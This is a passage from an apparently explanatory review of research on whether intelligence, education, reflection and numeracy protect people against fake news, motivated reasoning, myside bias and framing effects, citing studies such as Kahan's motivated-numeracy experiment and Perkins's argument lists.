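Sultan and colleagues estimate that education makes a difference of only 0.07 to discernment, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.13, so the difference may be zero. More educated people were also a little more inclined to accept headlines in general. In the model, people one standard deviation above the average level of education accept about 28% of false headlines and 74% of true ones, compared with about 26% and 69% for people one standard deviation below it. Most of the extra headlines that more educated people believe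 are therefore true. Sultan and colleagues call this tendency naïveté, but "gullible" is misleading because more educated people are no less accurate overall.

The comparison also holds CRT scores constant. If schooling improves discernment by making people more reflective, that improvement appears in the model as an effect of reflection. The finding is therefore that more schooling adds little to discernment among equally reflective people. It doesn't establish that schooling has no effect, and it is even weaker evidence about intelligence. The measure of education was also rough, with only three levels (secondary, undergraduate and graduate).

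#### News that suits one's politics

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people who fall for partisan fake news are "lazy, not biased." In their view, people believe false headlines because they don't stop to think, and thinking harder would help them even when a headline favors their party. Pennycook and Rand found that people with higher CRT scores were better at telling fake news from real news, including news that matched their politics. The best-known support for the rival account, motivated reflection, comes from research on numerate people interpreting politically charged data.

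Sultan and colleagues found some support for both accounts. People of both parties were more likely to believe headlines that suited their side, but they could tell true headlines from false ones about equally well whichever side the headlines suited. Reflection improved this ability for both kinds of headlines, as Pennycook and Rand would expect. However, people with high CRT scores had a stronger preference for headlines that suited their side, which is consistent with motivated reflection.

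Protection depends on how these effects combine. The table applies the model's estimates to typical headlines that are a standard deviation more or less congenial than average. It leaves out the small effects on discernment that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| CRT score | True, own side | False, own side | True, other side | False, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | 79% | 24% | 67% | 14% |
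| One standard deviation below average | 73% | 40% | 65% | 32% |

The more reflective person is somewhat more partisan. They believe 24% of false headlines from their own side, 10 percentage points more than from the other side, while the gap for the less reflective person is 8 points. But the less reflective person believes 32% of false headlines even from the opposing side, so for headlines like these, the more reflective person's better discernment easily outweighs their extra bias.

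The extra bias may not be real. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is small and some large, representative studies did not find it. Eight of the 31 experiments had no CRT scores, so the researchers filled in the average. They also used the language model GPT-4 to rate the headlines' political leanings. Familiarity could partly explain the partisan preference itself, since people see more news that favors their own side. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were much more likely to believe headlines they recognized, whether true or false. Earlier research found that familiarity has this effect at all levels of cognitive ability, so intelligence may offer little protection against repeated falsehoods.

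### How hard the tests were

Most of the items in these studies were crude. Nearly all the experiments that Trippas and colleagues pooled used the same 16 forms of syllogism. The pseudo-profound sentences came from random word generators. Researchers took most of the false headlines from fact-checking organizations such as Snopes and most of the true ones from mainstream news outlets, so participants may have told them apart by style without assessing the claims. A headline also makes a claim without arguing for it, so readers have little reasoning to check.

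No one wrote these items to deceive a particular reader, either. A skilled opponent could find out what the reader believes, hide the flaw where that reader is least likely to look, and prepare an answer to the obvious objection. Fraudsters do some of this, so fraud is a harder test of whether intelligence protects people.

We can't tell from these studies how much of the advantage would remain against a skilled deceiver. Ability makes little difference when a flaw is so obvious that everyone sees it or so well hidden that nobody does, and the measured effects are for flaws between those extremes. The more reflective person in the comparison above has a d′ of about 1.52, and the less reflective person about 0.86. A deceiver who lowered the more reflective person's d′ by 0.66 would leave them no better at telling true from false than the less reflective person is with ordinary fake news.

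## Numerical skill and political polarization

The best-known evidence for motivated reflection comes from an experiment in which people had to read a small table of numbers. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why Americans keep disagreeing about questions that evidence can help settle, such as whether people are causing dangerous climate change. One is that the public lacks the skill to understand the evidence, in which case highly skilled Democrats and Republicans should disagree less than other people do. The other is identity-protective cognition, the tendency to interpret evidence in ways that keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's political or cultural group. On this view, highly skilled people should disagree the most, because they have as much reason to fit in as anyone else and are better able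 to defend their group's position.

### A table that misleads at first glance

Some participants read about a test of a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes can clear up or get worse on their own, so the researchers in the story gave the cream to one group of patients but not to another, and counted the results after two weeks.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
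| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

The cream looks effective. Many more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and many more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). But the first comparison ignores the untreated patients, and the second ignores the fact that the treated group was more than twice as large. The right comparison is between the shares of each group that got better:

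- With the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 = 74.8%
- Without the cream: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 = 83.6%

Patients did almost nine percentage points better without the cream. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream helped but looked harmful.

Even among participants in the top half for numeracy, only 48% solved the problem. The success rate reached 75% only in roughly the top tenth. The numeracy test included all three CRT questions, so it measured the habit of checking as well as skill with numbers.

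### The same numbers about gun control

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a story about a city considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The table now showed how many cities had an increase or a decrease in crime, with and without such a ban. In one version, the correct reading was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, which suits most liberals. In the other, it was more likely to rise, which suits most conservatives. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, the usual mistake is again to compare 223 with 107 and forget the size of each group.

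The 1,111 participants were American adults from a nationally diverse online sample, and each saw only one table. Politics strongly affected how well they read the gun-control tables but made no meaningful difference with the skin-cream tables. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare partisans who had answered three numeracy questions correctly with partisans who had answered seven correctly. In the less numerate group, people whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics conflicted with it. In the more numerate group, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between those gaps has a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points.

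The same model shows how many points more often the numerate partisans answered correctly than the less numerate ones did:

| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer conflicts with their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numerate partisans were much better than other people at reading welcome results. They were no worse at reading unwelcome ones, but the experiment did not show that they were better. Averaged over the two versions, numeracy raised accuracy by about 12 points for conservatives and more than 20 for liberals. Accuracy and polarization increased together, as they did for the hypothetical Judge C, who was discerning but favored their own side.

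Taken at face value, the result shows that numerate people's advantage can shrink to almost nothing when they would like the misleading impression to be true. Someone who knew their politics could exploit this. Even so, the result doesn't show that numerate people are easier to mislead than less numerate people.

### Checking only the unwelcome answers

Kahan and colleagues think that people decide whether to do the calculation by how much they like the easy answer. Suppose a liberal glances at a gun-control table that seems to show that the ban increased crime. They dislike this conclusion, so they look again. If they are numerate enough to compare the percentages, they discover that the table supports the ban, but otherwise they probably stay with the wrong answer. If the headings are swapped, so that the table seems to show that the ban worked, the liberal is satisfied, stops there and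 gets it wrong, however numerate they are.

This account explains why less numerate partisans often missed the correct answer even when it suited their politics. If everyone had chosen their party's answer without looking at the data, the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate whenever that answer was correct.

Kahan and colleagues argue that such selective effort can be rational for the person who makes it. One citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues about it can lose their trust. Kahan and colleagues add that few factual questions become tied to group membership. Americans are not divided along party lines about whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for instance, and the researchers expect more skilled people to reach better conclusions on such questions.

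The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, accept the experiment's result for the sake of argument, but deny that this mechanism involves motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously adjusting the weight of evidence to serve some goal other than the truth. They argue that a numerate liberal who checks a table because its apparent result is unwelcome does the calculation correctly, without adjusting the weight of the evidence. The wish for a different result only explains why the liberal did the calculation. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this "motivation to reason", and conclude that the experiment's result does not support identity-protective cognition.

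They also find a gap in the mechanism. Numerate people often solved the skin-cream problem even though it didn't threaten their identity, so the lack of a threat can't explain why they would stop calculating when a gun-control table seemed to support their views. Perhaps numerate people were afraid of what they might find, but people with poor numeracy can avoid a calculation just as easily.

This objection matters more for the theory of motivated reasoning than for the question of who gets misled. A person who calculates honestly, but only when they dislike their first impression, will still accept mistaken conclusions that they like.

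### Climate risk and a test of open-mindedness

Kahan and colleagues connect the experiment to surveys, including one Kahan and others published in 2012, in which the Americans with the best understanding of science were the most divided over climate change. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, list similar findings about fracking, evolution and vaccine safety, based on measures ranging from education to analytical thinking. Surveys like these can't show that skill causes the division, because knowledgeable partisans may also follow politics more closely and so have heard more of their own side's arguments.

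An experiment Kahan published in 2013 comes closer to testing the cause. American partisans took the CRT, which the instructions described as a test of open-minded and reflective thinking. One group then read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it than skeptics, and another group read the opposite. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid if they had read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, while participants on the right rated it as more valid if they had read that skeptics do. The division was largest among participants who had scored highest on the test.

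The experiment required no calculation, so numerical skill can't explain the result. Kahan and colleagues suggest that reflective people were more likely to notice what the information implied about their side. But the experiment had no correct answer, so it can show that high scorers were more divided, not that they were more often wrong.

### Repeating the experiment

Kahan and colleagues' result seemed to hold up in the first years after they circulated it. The main early failure to replicate it was Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), which found political bias but no sign that it grew with numeracy. That study had only 55 participants, and the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a post on Kahan's website, used it to illustrate how evaluating a replication can go wrong. Kahan and Peters responded to claims of failed replication by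 repeating the original experiment with 1,596 people, and reported the same pattern.

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) count three further successes by other researchers. One tested 1,347 participants on issues including health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage. Another consisted of three studies on firearms regulation, and the third asked 504 Australians about climate change.

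Connor and colleagues' own results were different. They asked 746 people, most of them British, about skin cream or about a stricter immigration policy that was supposed to reduce radicalization. Participants' politics affected how well they read the immigration table, but this effect was no larger among the more numerate. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest difference. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, which may have changed how they reasoned. Still, the test for greater polarization among the numerate was far from significant (p = 0.72 and 0.87 for the two political scales they used), and they found no sign that numerate people were less polarized either.

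Persson and colleagues published *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* in 2021. Preregistration means recording the planned analysis before seeing the results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterward because it gives the desired result. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre list this study among those that did not find the numeracy effect.

Lind and colleagues (2022), with 1,015 participants, also failed to find greater bias among people with more numerical skill, though the bias itself was substantial. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69.3% of participants in the 2022 study answered correctly when the result agreed with their beliefs, compared with 50.5% when it didn't.

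The results may also conflict because numeracy increases bias only when the problem is very hard. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that tested this by giving 1,202 people easy, intermediate or difficult tables about several political issues. Participants did better on the easy tables, and numerate people did better overall, but the partisan gap stayed about the same at every level of difficulty and numeracy. The experiment was an imperfect test of Kahan's mechanism, because comparing the two numbers in the top row always gave the right answer, so people didn't need to calculate to correct a misleading first impression.

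The strongest evidence against the numeracy effect comes from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The study covered five contentious issues and used a large probability sample, drawn at random from the population rather than from volunteers in an online panel. People read the table more accurately when the result suited their politics. More numerate people read it more accurately whether or not the result suited them, which contradicts the pattern Kahan and colleagues reported for unwelcome results.

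Smaller differences in topic can matter too. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, although these were some of the most partisan subjects of the pandemic. But in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants favored studies that matched their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling the results of two invented studies apart, but the evidence on whether numeracy changed this bias was inconclusive.

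#### Making the calculation easier

If people fall back on their politics because the calculation is too much work, doing part of it for them should reduce this bias. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with tables about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. In the first experiment, 974 people in the United Kingdom tried to solve a problem, then tried again with instructions for the calculation. The instructions reduced the bias only slightly. In the second experiment, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias shrank substantially.

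This fits Kahan's claim that people often stop at an answer they like. It also suggests that knowing how to check may be less useful than having the check already done. Ballarini and Sloman found something similar in a small study. When they made people consider competing interpretations of the data, the more numerate participants were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. These participants seem to have been less biased when comparing interpretations they were given than when coming up with their own.

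### Could expectations explain the gap?

Partisans differ in what they expect to be true as well as in what they want to be true. Expectations may have affected the answers in Kahan and colleagues' study. For a person of average politics and numeracy, the chance of a correct answer was 26 percentage points higher when the table showed that the gun ban had failed. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people across the political spectrum already expected such a ban not to work.

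Tappin and colleagues argue that experiments of this kind do not separate the influence of what people want to be true from that of what they expect to be true. Swapping the column headings turns a result that suits liberals and matches their expectations into one that suits conservatives and surprises liberals. People find it harder to reason against their expectations even when they don't care about the answer, as in the syllogisms about cigarettes and addictive things.

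A small calculation shows how expectations alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that a quick look at a table gives the right impression 60% of the time. A liberal is 80% sure beforehand that a study will show crime falling after a gun ban, and a conservative is 80% sure that it will show crime rising. Both look quickly at the same table, and both get the impression that crime rose. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, tells each of them how far to trust that impression:

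odds that the table shows a rise = odds before looking × (0.6 / 0.4)

The liberal starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and ends with 0.375, a probability of 27%. The conservative starts with odds of 4 to 1 and ends with 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. The liberal therefore has good reason to suspect a misreading and look again, while the conservative has much less, just as an accountant might re-add a column only because the total looks wrong. If only numerate people can complete the check, numeracy will widen the gap between the two sides, even though neither side's wishes have affected its reasoning.

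These numbers are made up, but they show why we can't tell from the experiment whether people check selectively because of their expectations or because of loyalty. Even if expectations are the cause, the conservative in the example will still be misled whenever a deceptive table seems to support what they expected.

#### Separating expectations from motives

To tell the explanations apart, researchers must at least know what each person believed about the specific question before seeing the evidence. Tappin and colleagues therefore asked 501 Americans how likely it was that each of 16 political statements was true. Half of the statements favored Democrats if true, and half favored Republicans. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was correct two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again.

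Because the researchers knew the starting belief and the reliability of the signal, they could calculate what the new belief should be. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true and then sees "true" should move to 75%:

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

A person who moved to 80% would have overshot by 5 points. If political bias grows with ability, high CRT scorers should overshoot more than low scorers when the signal favors their party, or undershoot more when it doesn't.

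High scorers came closer to the correct answer than low scorers, whether the signals were favorable or unfavorable to their party. Low scorers responded too little to favorable signals and too much to unfavorable ones. Because high scorers responded more to favorable signals and less to unfavorable ones, researchers without the calculated benchmark could easily have mistaken their better reasoning for greater bias. A second study also found little evidence that analytical thinking magnified political bias.

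The experiment also measured what people believed afterward, which can differ from how they rate the evidence. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. They still raised their estimates of their own risk considerably. Someone who looked only at their criticism would have thought they were resisting the evidence.

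But a one-word signal gives clever people very little to reason about. It contains no flaw to find or calculation to skip, so the study tests how people revise their beliefs and provides little evidence about how they handle a misleading argument. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that their signals differ from the arguments in earlier research.

A better test would change what people hope for without changing what they expect. Researchers could show participants the skin-cream table, since no one has strong prior beliefs about the cream, and promise a random half a bonus if the cream turns out to work, whatever answer they give. Both halves would start with the same expectations on average and differ only in what they hoped for. If the numerate people in the bonus group then checked only the tables that seemed to show the cream failing, motives would be the better explanation.

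Adjusting for prior beliefs is less decisive because, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out, earlier motivated reasoning may have produced those beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues made this adjustment and still found that people read results more accurately when the results suited their politics. Expectations therefore may not explain the whole gap in accuracy, although a rating of someone's prior belief probably doesn't capture everything they expect.

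### Bias that doesn't depend on ability

Studies have now found the partisan gap in several countries and on issues from guns to immigration, though the pandemic tables are the clearest exception. The evidence that the gap grows with numeracy is much weaker. In the original experiment, the margin of error was almost as large as the effect, and the larger and more representative study by Stagnaro and colleagues contradicts the claim. Some of the other studies that failed to find the effect are weak evidence against it, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes far more participants than detecting a gap. Numeracy might still increase bias for particular issues or for unusually deceptive data.

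For now, it seems more likely that numerate people lean toward their own side about as much as everyone else but make fewer mistakes overall. Numeracy would then protect them only partly. If it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% on tables with unwelcome results and from 70% to 85% on tables with welcome ones, it would prevent many errors but leave the 20-point gap unchanged. A group of more numerate judges would reach better verdicts, but it would also need judges who lean the other way to cancel out the remaining bias.

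## Defending one's own side and overlooking one's own bias

In the numeracy experiments, researchers supplied the evidence and people only had to interpret it. In most disagreements, people also come up with their own reasons, which gives bias more ways to affect their conclusions. A person who is rationalizing starts with a conclusion they favor, looks for reasons to believe it and stops once they have enough. Because the reasons may all be true, the person feels they have thought impartially.

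Higher intelligence gives people no obvious reason to care less about their job, party or reputation, so it probably has little effect on which conclusions they favor. It should help them find reasons for those conclusions. It may also let them stop looking sooner, because they quickly have a case that sounds complete. Whether they go on to look for reasons against their view may depend more on habit than on ability. Afterward they remember the reasons they found but not the objections they never looked for, so finding more reasons may just make them more confident.

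### More reasons, mostly for one side

*Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) describes twelve experiments from the 1980s on how people argue about public issues. The journal published the old report for its historical importance, and the editor notes that it may contain the first use of the term "myside bias."

In one experiment, 20 high-school students gave a quick answer to a question about a nuclear freeze or school funding. They then had 15 minutes to list their thoughts, with instructions to show good thinking about the issue rather than to persuade anyone. On average they gave 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Students with higher scores on a short IQ test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53) but not for the other side (−0.18, indistinguishable from zero in such a small group).

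The pattern was similar among 99 college, graduate and law students, with correlations of 0.37 for their own side and −0.08 for the other. It did not appear among another 36 high-school students, whose IQ was not reliably related to either number. Perkins had no explanation for the difference.

Perkins concluded that more intelligent people were somewhat more biased, but that depends on how one measures bias. If someone gives three arguments for their view and one against, 75% of their arguments favor their own side. Someone who gives five for and one against is more persuasive, and 83% of their arguments favor their own side, but they have noticed just as many objections. The 20 students gave an average of 0.7 opposing arguments, so most must have given one or none, which left little variation for IQ to predict.

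The students had missed opposing arguments mainly because they hadn't looked for them. When an interviewer pressed them with general questions that gave no hints about the issue, they added an average of 3.8 arguments for their own side and 4.9 for the other, bringing opposing arguments to 45% of the total. IQ now had a correlation of 0.40 with the number of new opposing arguments, though with 20 students the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Perkins's team also tried a simple written request for reasons on both sides with 20 other students, but it raised the number of opposing arguments only from 0.8 to 2.0.

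### How the size of the bias relates to intelligence

Stanovich, West and Toplak have done much of the later research on this question, mostly with university students. Toplak and Stanovich asked students for arguments both for and against proposals such as letting people sell their organs. The students gave more arguments for their own side, but the imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability. Perkins had not explicitly asked college students for both sides, which may be why the more intelligent among them produced more lopsided lists.

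People's bias toward their own side is also unrelated to their intelligence when they criticize evidence. Klaczynski and colleagues gave participants descriptions of flawed experiments whose results either agreed or disagreed with the participants' opinions. Those with higher verbal ability wrote better critiques of both kinds of experiment. Participants tended to be harsher on the unwelcome results, and this tendency was equally strong regardless of ability. Stagnaro and colleagues found much the same with numeracy.

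Stanovich and West also tested American students for bias in favor of their own country. Some read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Each student saw only one version, so none could compare the two and correct for the bias. Students above the median in ability showed as much bias as students below it.

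The British Psychological Society article on intelligence tests calls myside bias "virtually independent of intelligence" in university samples. It says several classic errors, including anchoring (letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate), are also quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people with higher SAT scores do better on syllogisms in which logic and belief clash. But those tasks tell people to set aside their beliefs, which intelligence helps them do. A clever person reading about abortion or a dangerous car may not think to do so unprompted. Even when people are asked to judge only validity, some bias can remain. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Čavojová and colleagues in which people's views on abortion modestly distorted their judgments of syllogisms. Mostly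 they had trouble accepting valid arguments against their position, but they also had trouble rejecting invalid arguments for it.

Myside bias may be less independent of intelligence than the weak correlations suggest. University students span a narrow range of ability, which shrinks correlations here too. Researchers usually measure myside bias as the difference between two scores, which is noisier than the scores themselves and shrinks the correlations further. Myside bias is also unusual in its weak link to intelligence, since measures of rational thinking generally correlate positively with fluid intelligence, as Burgoyne (2021) notes in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*.

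### Seeing bias in other people

People who knew that they favored their own side could try to compensate, but most seem to think that others are more biased than they are. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin and colleagues first documented it in 2002 by describing biases to people and asking how susceptible they and the average American were to each.

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich reported that more intelligent people had a larger bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. The size of the blind spot correlated positively with students' self-reported SAT scores, Cognitive Reflection Test scores, need for cognition, and answers to a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, which is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. So even people who said they valued opposing evidence tended to have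 the blind spot.

People who say they are less biased than average have no blind spot if they are right. To check this, West and colleagues also gave the students tasks that measured some of the biases. The more able students were generally neither less nor more biased on those tasks than the others. The same was true of students who rated themselves as less biased than other people, so their confidence was unearned. *The New Yorker* nevertheless covered the research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid." A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that the original paper twice states that most cognitive biases are negatively correlated with ability.

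Later studies confirmed the blind spot but found different links with intelligence. Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found no relation with self-reported verbal SAT scores and a slightly negative one with math scores. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, suspected that people might misreport their SAT scores in ways related to the blind spot, so they gave participants an ability test. Ability correlated with the blind spot at 0.20 in both of their experiments, but its correlations with participants' ratings of their own bias and of other people's differed between the two.

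| Correlation of ability with | Experiment 1 (653 people) | Experiment 2 (404 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the blind spot | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rating of one's own bias | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Rating of other people's bias | −0.02 | 0.20 |

In the first experiment, more able participants thought they were less biased. In the second, they rated their own bias the same as other participants rated theirs, but they rated other people as more biased. Only the first result looks like overlooking one's own bias. The experiments covered different biases, and participants in the second completed tasks measuring those biases before giving their ratings, so it's hard to say why the results differed.

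Abler people also did better on those tasks than West and colleagues had found. They were less prone to anchoring, to judging a decision by its outcome and to belief bias in syllogisms, though not to the other three biases tested. But their better performance did not explain their larger blind spot. The correlation of 0.20 between ability and blind spot size is also small. In a random pair of people, the one with the higher ability score would have the larger blind spot about 56% of the time.

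Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, and then rate the average respondent. They may be repeating what they have just read, which is about people in general and gives them no information about themselves. In support of this, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings and were more often above the midpoint of the scale. Pronin and colleagues had also asked people to rate one of their parents, and participants generally rated the parent about as unbiased as themselves. This explains the average blind spot better than it explains the link with ability, unless more able people pay more attention to the description.

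### Lazy with one's own arguments, strict with other people's

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for why intelligence would not remove myside bias. Their argumentative theory holds that human reasoning evolved mainly to justify oneself to others, persuade them, and evaluate the reasons they offer. Persuading others requires reasons for one's own side, so on this theory, reasoning that works normally would produce myside bias.

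On this theory, people are lazy about checking their own arguments because they can wait for someone else to object. Listeners have to be stricter, since accepting a bad argument could harm them. The online essay *Why Intelligence Doesn’t Improve Reasoning* says it is well documented that people are much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments than in their own. It adds that the theory explains why reasoning in groups can lead to better results. If each member argues for a different answer and checks the others' arguments, the group can benefit from its members' biases.

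Perkins's results fit well with the theory's claim that people reason lazily. Students who had offered fewer than one opposing argument on average produced almost five more when someone pressed them. Other experiments suggest that people don't realize how little work they have done. After writing out an argument for their position, participants lowered their ratings of how well they could justify it. Caring about the issue made the initial ratings less accurate, but thinking about counterarguments beforehand removed that effect.

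The theory gives a reason to prefer a judge who has not taken a side. Such a judge evaluates only other people's arguments and has no earlier position to protect. A judge who has already announced an answer has a stake in it, and will be strict mainly with the arguments against it. More intelligence would help an uncommitted judge test both sides, but it might mostly give a committed judge better replies. It would therefore make sense for judges to hear the arguments before stating an opinion, although judges of AI debates may arrive with prior beliefs that no procedure can remove.

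Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim is hard to test, and familiarity could explain much of the same behavior. People know more reasons for their own opinions because those reasons led them to the opinions, or because their friends keep repeating the reasons. They may be slow to think of objections because they have rarely heard any.

Private decisions are another difficulty for the theory. Perkins recruited 39 adults facing a major decision about matters such as work, health or family. When they wrote about it, only 56% of their arguments favored the option they leaned toward, compared with 71% when they wrote about a nuclear freeze. They had thought about the personal decision for an average of 125 hours, presumably more to choose well than to win an argument. But Perkins had deliberately sought people who were struggling to decide, so the result may only show that undecided people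 reason more evenly.

People also seem to be stricter with other people's arguments when they disagree with them. Stanovich and West's students rated other people's arguments about abortion, which experts considered about equally good, and gave higher ratings to those on their own side. The Nijmegen students also missed flaws in a stranger's arguments. People may therefore be as lenient with an adviser who agrees with them as they are with themselves.

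### Whether training in argument removes bias

Like raw ability, training in argument may not make people more even-handed. Perkins tested first-year law students at a prestigious school. At the start of the year, they gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and 0.9 for the other, and neither number had changed reliably by the end. After a high-school debate class that stressed looking at both sides, students gave one more argument for their own side and no more for the other.

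Professional philosophers are a more demanding test because they spend their careers examining arguments, and earlier research found that they do unusually well on the CRT. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 academics from other fields. They looked for order effects, in which a judgment depends on what the person considered beforehand, and framing effects, in which it depends on how equivalent options are worded.

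The test for order effects used versions of the trolley problem, which most of the philosophers knew. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the "push" case, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into its path, and in the "drop" case, by using a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated the switch case and one of the other two on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, and order affected the philosophers' ratings as much as everyone else's.

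The framing test described a disease that would kill 800 people unless the authorities acted, or a similar nuclear accident. One program would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described by how many would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

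Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other ways of describing each case. They took up to twice as long as the others, but the effects were no smaller. The order effects were also no smaller for philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion on them.

A framing effect is not necessarily irrational. Mandel points out that people may understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200," which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording would then affect answers just as much when a scenario came second, but answers to second scenarios were closer to an even split. They acknowledge that other rational explanations are possible.

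In two other studies, philosophers' skills also didn't make them immune to bias. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found that professional philosophers, like other people, judged an act differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else doing it. The difference was about the same size in both groups but went in opposite directions. In research excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing irrelevant associations of words but just as prone to a comprehension bias that this skill should have prevented.

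Order and framing effects are different from myside bias, since nobody in these experiments had a side to defend. They matter for sophistry because a speaker can use order and wording to change even an expert's verdict without saying anything false. More worryingly, experts may then find a principle to justify that verdict. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. Acceptance was 62% with one order and 46% with the other. The larger study did not reproduce this effect, finding acceptance rates of 59% and 62%. It did find that seeing the push case instead of the drop case changed philosophers' views of a different principle, about harming people face to face, while other academics'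 views did not detectably change. The evidence that philosophers are especially good at rationalizing in this way is therefore mixed.

### More bias, or bias that is harder to correct

People who cite this research often slide from saying that intelligence doesn't reduce myside bias to saying that intelligence increases it, or that it makes biased people harder to correct. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

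There is good evidence that intelligence does little to reduce myside bias, at least among university students who have not been warned to set their opinions aside. Different researchers have found this with different tasks, including producing arguments and judging arguments or evidence.

The claim that intelligence increases the bias is based mainly on Perkins's lopsided lists of arguments and on the disputed numeracy effect. The lists are reasonable evidence that intelligent people make a better case for their own side, but in Toplak and Stanovich's study, which asked for both sides, the imbalance did not grow with ability. The bias blind spot can't show whether the claim is true because it concerns how people rate themselves.

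Intelligent people might be harder to correct because they have more arguments to fall back on. The most direct evidence is again from Perkins's 20 students, who reconsidered their answers after the interviewer had drawn out arguments on both sides. Students with higher IQs changed less (a correlation of −0.55) and tended to end up more confident. But only eight students changed their answer or their confidence at all, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to −0.8. The questions also had no agreed answer, so a student who didn't change their mind was not necessarily making a mistake. In the experiments by Hutmacher and colleagues, more intelligent people changed their attitudes more after a correction, but they had only just read the misinformation and had never had to defend it. Nobody seems to have tested the most important question here, whether intelligent people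 who have argued for a false conclusion are slower to give it up when they see good evidence against it.

People of differing intelligence seem able to learn to look at the other side. Perkins's team gave 37 high-school students 16 lessons in which they practiced finding reasons against their own opinions. The number of opposing arguments they gave rose from 1.2 to 2.3, and two of the classes improved about equally despite a significant difference in IQ. There was no untaught comparison group, but the debate students, who took the same kind of test, had made no such gain. It is less clear whether listing more objections changes anyone's conclusions. Nearly half of all the arguments given in the interviews were for the other side, but 17 of the 20 students kept their original answer afterward.

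## Scams, financial fraud and phishing

Fraudsters choose whom to approach and drop any script that stops working. Their targets usually have no opinion to defend until they make the first payment.

### How a scam works on its target

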